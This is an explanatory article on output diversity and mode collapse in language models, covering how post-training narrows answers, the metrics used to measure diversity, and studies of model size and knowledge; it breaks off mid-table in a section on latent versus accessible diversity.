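# Output diversity and mode collapse in language models trained for reasoning and knowledge

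## What output diversity is and how a model is trained

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers to the same prompt differ across repeated samples. Many prompts have more than one good answer, such as a request for a short story, a theorem with two different proofs, or a question on which thoughtful people disagree. A model trained only to predict text usually gives a wide range of answers to such prompts, but a much narrower range after the further training that makes it a useful assistant. Researchers call severe narrowing mode collapse. They still disagree about which part of the training causes it, how much of it comes from training for reasoning or for knowledge, and whether the remaining answers are the ones most people would give.

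### Answers as random draws

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any prompt, the model defines a distribution over possible answers, and the user sees one draw from it.

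In this simplified example, the prompt is "Name a tree" and only four answers are possible. The table below shows the chance of each answer, in per cent, for a model with a spread distribution and one with a collapsed distribution. The figures are invented.

| Model and temperature | Oak | Maple | Pine | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, temperature 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Spread, temperature 0.5 | 53 | 30 | 13 | 3 |
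| Spread, temperature 2 | 33 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Collapsed, temperature 1 | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed, temperature 2 | 77 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At temperature 1, eight draws from the collapsed model are all "oak" about 78% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for the spread model. Temperature is a sampling setting that doesn't change the model itself. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Values below 1 favour the most likely answer, values above 1 flatten the distribution, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

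The real figures for this prompt are close to the collapsed rows. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave "Name a tree" and 95 similar prompts to 105 models, up to eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. Oak made up 95% of all the answers to "Name a tree". In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave oak as their first answer. The 95% figure pools all the models, so it reflects both how often each model repeats itself and how much the models agree with each other. Parikh also could not fully control the temperature. When he requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as they had at temperature 1.

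Asking for variety does not necessarily restore it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested the most direct request, a prompt that states the probabilities and asks for a draw. Over 200 calls for each target distribution, one answer came up in more than 94% of calls, even when the prompt called for something like a 30–70 split. Swapping the two probabilities only changed which answer came up every time.

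### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network with random initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, answers in two sentences and stops.

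Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The model learns the question-and-answer format at this stage.

Preference training uses judgments of whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two answers is better, developers fit a reward model that predicts those marks, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before preference training.

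Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check and rewards an answer only if it passes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name as a final training stage, for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check. RLVR has since become the main reward method for training models to reason.

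Reasoning here means chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers teach it by fine-tuning on worked solutions, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or by both, one after the other.

Most commercial developers keep their intermediate models private, which is why so much of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the model at every stage. The Think branch goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR and learns to write a reasoning trace before it answers. The Instruct branch goes through the same three stages with different data and answers directly. The RL-Zero branch applies RLVR straight to the base model. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Late in base training,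 the team deliberately added instructions and reasoning traces, so a comparison with the Olmo 3 base model may miss some narrowing that had already happened.

### Mode collapse and where the term came from

A mode is one distinct answer, however it is worded, so "oak" and "an oak tree" are the same mode. Mode collapse happens when a model concentrates its probability on a few modes even though others are acceptable. The term came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are image generators trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish their pictures from real ones. A collapsed GAN produces only a few kinds of picture and misses most of the variety in its training set.

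Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, brought the term to language models. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 produced nearly the same paragraph every time, to the effect that there is no one answer. It often assigned a single token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42.

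Janus also tried to fix this by raising the temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it departed from the stock reply. A high temperature affects every token of a long answer, including the many places where only one or two continuations make sense, so it makes gibberish more likely along with the missing alternatives.

Janus originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF in both the post's title and its text, but withdrew that claim within weeks after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* pointed to OpenAI's description of the training as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. RLHF could still have contributed, because earlier models had written those outputs and nobody outside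 OpenAI knew how it had trained them.

A reply from Conjecture in early 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and on some prompts the base model was the least varied of the three. This is thin evidence, as the reply acknowledges, because it tested only a handful of prompts. One commenter also objected that the reply used the wrong measure. It measured the spread of probability over the next token, which can stay wide even when all of a model's stories end at a wedding party. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much less varied than the other model at poetry.

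By mid-2023, published research had linked mode collapse to reinforcement learning. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed it among the method's known problems and offered a plausible cause. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for putting high probability on whatever scores best. Because each answer is scored separately, the model loses no reward by repeating itself. The term was still not widely known the next year. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), a study of 4,374 machine-written stories, found OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo more repetitive than its predecessors and presented the finding as the first report of mode collapse in a large language model.

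Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare content when developers train successive models on text that earlier models generated. It is different from mode collapse, but the names are easy to confuse, and *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) cites research on model collapse as research on mode collapse.

### Repetition, agreement and the majority

People who complain that AI answers are all alike may mean that one model repeats itself, that different models give similar answers, or that answers drift toward what most people would say. Evidence for one is often offered as evidence for the others, but Parikh's data show that they do not always occur together.

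A model can repeat itself without agreeing with other models. When asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times, while the usual answer among the other models was cheddar. Models can also agree with each other on an answer that isn't the most common one among people. Parikh compared the two groups in the 14 categories where he had the full range of human answers, counting each model's most frequent answer as one vote. On average, the models' top answer took 75% of their votes, while 34% of people gave the top human answer. The two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

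The human data in this comparison come only from American students around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, whereas each model had to name one. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a model's modal answer (the one it gives most often) cannot stand in for the majority answer of any group of people unless that group has been surveyed.

### Reasoning in the weights and reasoning before an answer

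"Reasoning reduces diversity" can also refer to two different effects. Training for reasoning changes a model's weights, which may reduce diversity even when the model answers without a chain of thought. Writing out a chain of thought when the model runs might also narrow the answer by itself, for instance if the model settles on one option before it begins the final answer.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested whether the loss of diversity comes from a model's weights or from the reasoning it writes before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think answered directly, and compared its final answers with those it gave after reasoning as usual. Accuracy fell by 18% on school-level word problems and by 32% on competition geometry, but diversity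 hardly changed. Answers became slightly more varied in story writing and in tasks with strict formatting rules, though the gain on the latter was about a sixth of what the model had lost since its base stage. In this model, the loss of diversity comes from the weights. However, the test puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, and it measures only the final answers, so the ways the model reached them may have varied more.

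Parikh's survey suggests the opposite. For 25 models that let the user switch reasoning off, he measured how surprising each answer was given the other models' answers. The average was 2.10 bits with reasoning off and 1.54 bits with the services' default settings, so the default answers were roughly one and a half times as likely given the other models' answers. The default settings gave more conventional answers for 22 of the 25 models.

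The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's answers differ from each other, while Parikh measured how much they differ from everyone else's. A model can switch from an answer that only it favours to the common one without becoming more repetitive. The tasks also differ, since a one-word reply can vary in little except the choice of word. Run-time reasoning may well make such choices more conventional, but the Olmo 3 result gives little reason to expect that switching it off will restore variety in longer answers.

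### What "knowledge training" can mean

Unlike reasoning training, which refers to identifiable stages, training for knowledge has no stage of its own. The phrase covers several practices that could affect diversity differently.

Training a model for knowledge can mean using more pretraining text, or text chosen for its facts. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more selected to improve performance on mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. It can also mean training a larger model, since larger models generally retain more facts. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones when continuing "Once upon a time". Because size and knowledge rise together in this comparison, it cannot separate their effects on diversity.

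The remaining sense is fine-tuning for factual accuracy. Lambert and colleagues list knowledge recall among the skills that Tülu 3's post-training should improve. But on PopQA, a test of factual recall, the largest Tülu 3 model scored 55.7 after SFT, 55.4 after DPO and 55.5 after RLVR. DPO and RLVR could greatly change how the model answers while adding almost nothing to its recall on that test.

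### When narrowing is a gain

A model that answers 17 times 24 with 398, 408 or 418 has more diverse output than one that always answers 408, but it is less accurate. Much of post-training is meant to remove this kind of variety. Casper and colleagues extend the point to uncertain answers. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, saying "probably" every time serves users better than saying "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. The second approach produces more varied answers, but anyone who asks only once gets a misleading one.

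Reduced diversity is a loss when acceptable answers disappear along with the wrong ones. For some requests, the distribution of answers matters. If the doctors in a model's stories are always men, the pattern can't be seen in any single story, and a reward that scores stories one at a time cannot correct it. Even tasks with a definite check often allow many correct answers, since two programs can pass the same tests by different methods. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured correct-answer diversity, the variety among correct answers only. On short Python problems, 38% of the total drop in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted. On prompts with strict formatting rules, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety was among answers that had followed the instructions.

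## How diversity is measured

Any measure of output diversity needs a rule for when two answers count as different. One-word answers such as "oak" and "maple" are easy to tell apart, but two stories can have the same plot without sharing a sentence, and two essays can share most of their sentences but reach opposite conclusions. Researchers have based rules on wording, on meaning, on whether answers contradict each other and, for code, on what the program does when run. The same set of answers can look varied under one rule and nearly identical under another.

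### Wording, meaning and contradiction

The cheapest rule counts distinct word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a set of answers is lexically diverse if it rarely reuses the same ones. Longer answers contain more n-grams, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the count of distinct ones by the number expected from random text of the same length:

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

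U is the number of distinct n-grams across all the sampled answers, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the model's vocabulary size. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n from 1 to 5.

EAD does not account for meaning. Suppose one model writes "The dog found a bone", "The dog found a ring" and "The dog found a body". Another writes "A sailor comes home to his wife", "After years at sea the mariner returns to his spouse" and "The seaman is reunited at last with the woman he married". The sailor sentences score much higher, with 23 distinct words out of 28 compared with 7 out of 15, even though they all tell the same story and the dog sentences open three different ones.

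Lexical diversity can rise while semantic diversity falls. Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD for generated stories rose from 0.23 with the base model to 0.80 with Olmo 3 Think, while a measure based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories were similar in content but more varied in wording. Repetition within each story may also contribute to the difference in EAD. EAD pools the n-grams from all the answers, so a base model that gets stuck in a loop scores low even if no two of its stories are alike.

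Semantic diversity measures how much answers differ in meaning, using sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space, and answers with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which indicates unrelated meanings. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

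This handles the sailor stories well, but answers to the same prompt share a subject, which raises their cosine similarity whatever they claim. "Coffee is good for you" and "coffee is bad for you" may have similar embeddings. Researchers also disagree about how similar two embeddings must be before the answers count as the same.

An average distance is hard to interpret, so some studies convert the same cosines into an effective number of answers, called the Vendi score. For K answers, the researcher puts all the pairwise cosines into a K-by-K table, divides every entry by K and computes the table's eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

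Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. Real answers to one prompt fall between these extremes, where reading the score as an "effective number" of distinct answers can mislead. If sixteen answers split evenly between two ideas whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is about 1.4. If all sixteen express different ideas, with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, the score is about 2.7. A score near 2 therefore doesn't mean that the answers contain two ideas. Karouzos and colleagues note that the Vendi score and average embedding distance both come from the same cosines, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

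Diversity can be measured by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The score for a pair of answers is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders. NLI diversity is 1 minus the average score over all pairs. It is near 0 when the answers imply each other, near 1 when they neither imply nor contradict each other, and above 1 when they contradict each other more than they agree.

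Developers train these classifiers on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare two answers sentence by sentence, matching first with first, second with second, and so on. An extra opening sentence in one answer misaligns all the later comparisons. The method is also meaningless for program code. A high score is ambiguous, because a model that contradicts itself on a contested question may be offering a range of views or may be incoherent.

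### Sorting answers into modes

Users usually want to know how many different answers the samples contain. Counting them requires sorting the samples into modes, and a person or an automated method has to judge which samples belong together.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. Their software sorts samples into groups by comparing each new answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The distinct score is the number of groups among k samples.

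The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix. Errors can affect the diversity score considerably because every sample goes through several comparisons. Suppose the classifier wrongly split equivalent answers one time in five, with independent errors. A model that gave the same answer ten times would then score about 2 instead of 1. If it wrongly merged different answers one time in five, ten different answers would score about 5.5 instead of 10. Some models in the study scored below 2 and one scored above 6, so errors on clear cases are probably rarer than one in five. Still, mistakes of both kinds would make collapsed and varied models look more alike than they are.

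For some tasks, a program can sort answers into modes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. The check that marks an answer correct also identifies its mode. In a graph-colouring problem, the mode is the full assignment of colours. In an arithmetic puzzle, it is the expression, with "3 + 6" and "6 + 3" treated as the same. In the Python problems, it is the list of outputs on fixed inputs, so two programs with different code but the same outputs count as one mode.

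Using a program to recognise solutions avoids a classifier's mistakes, but people still have to decide what counts as a different solution. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser definitions, most of their results held, though the Python results changed more than the others. The approach also excludes tasks where a program can't recognise a solution, such as writing stories or giving advice and opinions. In ModeBench, models give only their answers, so it doesn't measure variety in the reasoning behind them.

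### Pass@K, distinct@K and PCMD

Once every sample has a mark for correctness and a mode, three formulas cover most of what researchers report. For a single problem, let P be the chance that one sample is correct, and let q be the share of correct answers that belongs to a given mode. For K samples:

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − Pq)^K], summed over the modes

PCMD = 1 − Σ q², summed over the modes

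If each sample is correct with probability P, all K samples fail with probability (1 − P)^K, so pass@K is the chance that at least one succeeds. A mode that makes up a fraction q of correct answers appears in any one sample with probability Pq. Distinct@K adds up each mode's chance of appearing at least once in K samples, which gives the expected number of different correct answers. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the chance that two independently drawn correct answers belong to different modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose it because pass@K and distinct@K both rise when a model becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers are no more diverse.

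On a problem with two solutions, model A might be right 90% of the time but give the same solution in 95% of its correct answers. Model B might be right only 20% of the time but split its correct answers evenly between the two solutions.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer (P) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Split between the two solutions | 95/5 | 50/50 |
| pass@8 | over 0.999 | 0.83 |
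| distinct@8 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| PCMD | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD) | 1.1 | 2 |

Model A produces its more common solution with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 per sample, so eight samples almost certainly include it. Its rare solution has a probability of 0.045 per sample and a 31% chance of appearing among the eight, so the expected number of distinct solutions is 1.31. Model B produces each solution with probability 0.1 per sample, which gives each a 57% chance of appearing and an expected number of 1.14. Model A therefore looks more diverse by distinct@8, although it produces one solution far more often than the other and model B produces both equally often. Subtracting pass@8 from distinct@8, to count only the solutions beyond the first, gives about 0.31 for both models, so it still doesn't show that model B is more diverse.

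PCMD gives the expected ranking but has gaps of its own. Researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of samples. If n answers are correct and n_m of them belong to mode m, the estimate is

1 − Σ n_m(n_m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

which requires at least two correct answers. With eight samples, model B would have fewer than two about half the time, and the problem would then drop out of its average. So a weak model's PCMD comes mostly from the problems it finds easiest. d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 usable problems on each side when they compare models before and after training, but the two sides may still cover different problems.

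PCMD is also almost insensitive to rare solutions. If model A spread its remaining 5% evenly over fifty solutions instead of giving it all to one, its PCMD would rise only from 0.095 to 0.097. Someone searching for an unusual proof would care about those fifty, and distinct@K with a large K would reveal them. Neither metric measures the quality of the extra solutions.

Pass@K should be computed for each problem and then averaged across the benchmark. If a model always solves one of a benchmark's two problems and never solves the other, its average pass@8 is 0.5. Putting the average success rate of 0.5 into the pass@8 formula would instead give 0.996, which wrongly suggests that the model can solve both problems with enough attempts.

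### Separating removed errors from lost alternatives

Measures that don't check correctness count mistakes as variety, so training that removes a base model's errors shows up as a loss of diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues split a loss of diversity into two parts. They compute embedding diversity over all the samples (D_a) and over the correct samples alone (D_c). The drop in D_c measures how much more alike the correct answers have become. They attribute the rest of the drop in D_a to the removal of errors.

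On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, total diversity (D_a) fell from 0.291 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.089 in the final Think model. Diversity among correct answers (D_c) fell from 0.196 to 0.064. Narrowing among correct answers therefore made up about 65% of the total loss (0.132 of 0.202). The paper's text gives this share as 38%, which doesn't match its table. For prompts with strict formatting rules, the share for the same model is 83% in the text and about 95% based on the table. The table implies a larger loss of acceptable answers in both cases, but the exact shares are uncertain.

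The gap between D_a and D_c also measures variety among errors only roughly, because D_a includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Like PCMD, D_c requires two correct samples. The base model solved only 19% of its MBPP attempts, compared with 44% for the Think model, so its D_c covers fewer and probably easier problems.

### Temperature and answer length

Sampling settings affect all of these scores. In the invented tree example from the previous section, two samples from the spread model are different trees 70% of the time at temperature 1 and 61% at temperature 0.5. Two samples from the collapsed model differ 6% of the time at temperature 1 and 39% at temperature 2.

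Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This keeps the comparison even, but it probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which further reduces rare answers. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 to give models the best chance of variety, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. In Parikh's survey, many commercial services didn't respond to the temperature he requested.

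Length can also distort the scores, and EAD corrects for it less than one would expect from its formula. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 8,000 tokens of text, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 7,690, so dividing by it instead of by 8,000 changes the score by only 4%. The formula assumes that every token is equally likely, but real text often repeats words like "the", which lowers the scores of long answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain how their models ranked on diversity.

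### Comparing a model with people

A model can be as varied as a group of people and still give the wrong mix of answers. If 40% of people name oak, 30% maple, 20% pine and 10% willow, a model that answers 10, 20, 30 and 40% in that order is exactly as diverse as they are, but it has their preferences backwards. To detect this, researchers measure the distance between the two distributions. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with average m, it is

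JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. In this example, the reversed model is 0.15 away from the people's answers, and a model that says "oak" 97% of the time and splits the rest evenly is 0.32 away.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, use this divergence to compare models. They also use two simpler measures, the number of top-five answers that two distributions share and the total probability outside the top five. The models chose among 300 airports by writing out a probability for each, because drawing enough samples would have cost too much. These stated probabilities are adequate for testing whether a model states the same preferences each time, which was their aim. They are a weaker guide to the answers users would receive, since models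 often fail to sample from a distribution even when the prompt specifies it.

Measuring the distance from human answers also requires a fixed list of options and a survey of a stated group, which most open-ended requests don't have. NoveltyBench makes a looser comparison between how many different answers a model gives and how many a group of people gives. The team wrote 100 of its 1,100 prompts to cover random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from real ChatGPT conversations, which GPT-4o filtered for requests with several good answers. GPT-4o's choices matched human judgment on 85 of 100 prompts that the team checked.

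Eight members of the team answered each of the 100 prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sampled answers. When asked for a Fields Medal winner, the eight people named seven different mathematicians, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five samples.

Zhang and colleagues also score usefulness. They imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. A reward model rates every answer from 1 to 10, repeats earn nothing, and later answers count for less because the user may have stopped:

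utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i, summed over the new answers only

Here p is 0.8, k is the number of samples and u_i is the rating of answer i. With ten samples, the first answer carries 22% of the weight, so a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.2 out of 10. The table shows averages over all the prompts for some of the 20 models.

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility (out of 10) |
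|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but had lower utility than GPT-4o, which suggests that much of its variety was of poor quality. Gemma 2 2B combined variety and quality better than any other model in the study. To compare models with people directly, the team drew eight samples per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and all three were less varied than the eight humans. They came close to the humans' variety only when each new request asked for a different answer and the earlier answers were still in context.

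The human figure is probably too low, because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But the test compares one model with a group, and any one of those people would probably name the same car every time. An assistant should behave like one consistent adviser for some requests and like a crowd for others, and Zhang and colleagues do not establish how much variety users want.

These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't show how current models compare with people. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) later used the benchmark to test a prompting method, but with eight samples per prompt, so its counts can't be compared with the ten-sample scores above. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested 2026 models and found fewer than 1.5 effective modes in each. However, they used puzzles and code, and had no human answers for comparison.

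## Model size, factual knowledge and the range of answers

When asked to name a physicist, a model that knows more of them might give more varied answers, or it might say Einstein even more often. Among models trained as assistants, larger ones tend to give a narrower range of answers, though there are exceptions. Size is only a rough measure of knowledge. When researchers keep asking a model for more answers, it can often produce dozens that it almost never gives otherwise, so a narrow range is poor evidence that the model knows little.

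### Counting claims instead of answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the variety of claims about the world in a model's answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Some topics were general, like nuclear weapons or feminism, and the rest were events and public figures from 12 countries. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, and the open ones had between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

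Llama 3.1 70B split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims. An NLI classifier then compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones, and the software grouped two claims only if each implied the other. This two-way test separates opposite claims, which embeddings can confuse. An automated check found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group, so the answers look somewhat more varied than they are.

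The score is the Hill–Shannon diversity, an effective number of distinct claims:

HSD = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each group's share of all the claims. Four equally common groups score 4, and four with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% score 3.6. A varied model keeps producing new claims after a repetitive one has run out, so taking the same number of claims from both would understate the gap. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the chance that the next claim would belong to a group already seen. If 200 of 1,000 claims occurred only once, coverage is about 80%. For each topic, they then shortened the models' samples to match the lowest coverage among them.

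This score differs from output diversity as used in earlier sections. It pools claims across many prompts, so a model that wrote the same essay with 500 distinct claims every time would score 500. Longer and more detailed answers raise the score even if they are all the same. The team also did not check whether the claims were true, so false claims can raise it too.

### Web pages and retrieved documents

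For comparison, the team applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. These averaged 3,110 effective claims, about 19% more than the most diverse model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples had lower coverage than the models' samples. But many people wrote those 40 pages, so this again compares a single model with a group.

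Wright and colleagues also tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages, here from the top 20 search results, and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600, a gain of 70%. Because retrieval gives a model more facts without changing its weights, it comes closest in this study to adding knowledge alone, and the gain suggests that more knowledge widened the range of answers.

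However, the team shuffled the passages so that different prompts came with different text, which explains part of the gain because varied input tends to produce varied output. Topics from countries with more diverse search results also gained more, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics.

Without retrieval, the models' claims leaned towards what English speakers have written. Wright and colleagues compared claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version matched a significantly wider range of claims for five countries, and the local version did so for none. All the prompts were in English, which may partly explain this.

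### Larger models and narrower answers

Without retrieval, medium-sized models (roughly 9 to 27 billion parameters) made about 910 effective claims. Small models made 219 more and large models 186 fewer, so large models made about 36% fewer than small ones. The margins of error were about ±45, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and therefore concentrate on fewer continuations, but they did not test this. Small models also tend to make more factual errors, and some of their extra claims may be false.

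The effect of model size depends on how diversity is measured. The effect disappeared, as did the benefit of retrieval, when the team compared whole answers by embedding similarity. Embeddings may be too coarse to capture which claims an answer makes, but a reader who cares about an essay's overall content might reasonably prefer this measure.

In every model family except Qwen, claims generally became more diverse from one release to the next, and GPT-5 made more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o. This is evidence against the idea that knowledge itself narrows answers, because newer models usually know at least as much as their predecessors.

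Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) found a size effect in the same direction using a different method in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of climate policy. They asked models for a climate solution in one sentence, using 64 wordings and 50 samples of each. For eight open model families, they compared a base model of about 8 billion parameters, its post-trained version, and the largest post-trained version, which had between 27 and 80 billion. They used GPT-5-mini to extract keywords from the answers and measured the average embedding distance between them. The base models gave the most varied answers, followed by the small post-trained models and then the large ones.

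The method also shows which answers became more or less common. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times the odds for a small base model. The change in frequency is much smaller. For example, if the base model had mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the large model would do so in about 92%. Alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches came up less often. On poverty and homelessness, the spread of keywords fell from 0.71 in the small base models to 0.59 in the large post-trained ones, which mentioned universal basic income more often and landlord reform less often.

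Peter and colleagues connect the climate result to a preference for technical fixes that scholars had already criticised in public debate. The remaining answers look conventional, although they did not survey anyone to check.

The comparison includes no large base models. A large post-trained model could give a narrower range of answers because of its size, because its developers post-trained it differently, or because the same post-training has a stronger effect on larger models. Every model in the claims study had also gone through post-training, so neither study can show that size narrows a model's range of answers before post-training.

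In the airport study by Huang and colleagues, larger models did not always give a narrower range of answers. When Llama models wrote out a traveller's likely destinations, the 8-billion-parameter version listed 72 airports on average, the 70-billion version 29 and the 405-billion version 45.

This exception is weaker than it looks. The models differ in training as well as size, since the 70-billion-parameter model is from Llama 3.3 and the other two are from Llama 3.1. By another measure, the two larger models were equally concentrated. Each gave its top destination a probability of about 17%, compared with 9% for the smallest. Some of the smallest model's breadth may be noise, since in one test it kept adding new airports until the seventeenth of 20 samples, while the larger two stopped by the fourth. The task also required little factual recall, because the prompt listed all 300 airports.

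Model size affected which answer ranked first as well as how many different answers there were. Across 20 traveller profiles, the two larger Llama models had the same top destination only 30% of the time. The largest model therefore often favoured different destinations, rather than just favouring the second-largest model's top choices more strongly.

### Knowledge held but not expressed

These studies measure the knowledge that appears in models' outputs, which can be much less than the knowledge stored in the models. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) separate the two in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. Accessible diversity is the range of valid answers that appear when many users send the same ordinary prompt. Latent diversity is the range that appears when each new prompt includes the earlier answers and a request for a different one.

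The team asked ten models about well-known people in six professions, including physicists, poets and women philosophers. Each of the 36 prompts covered one profession and asked for a name, short biography, article, quotation, poem or story. GPT-4o identified the person in each answer, and the team counted only real people who were well known in that profession. The table shows the average number of different people per prompt.

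| Model | 10 ordinary samples | 100 requests excluding earlier names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9 | 88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.0 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 67 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.8 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 41 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.2 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.0 | 26 |

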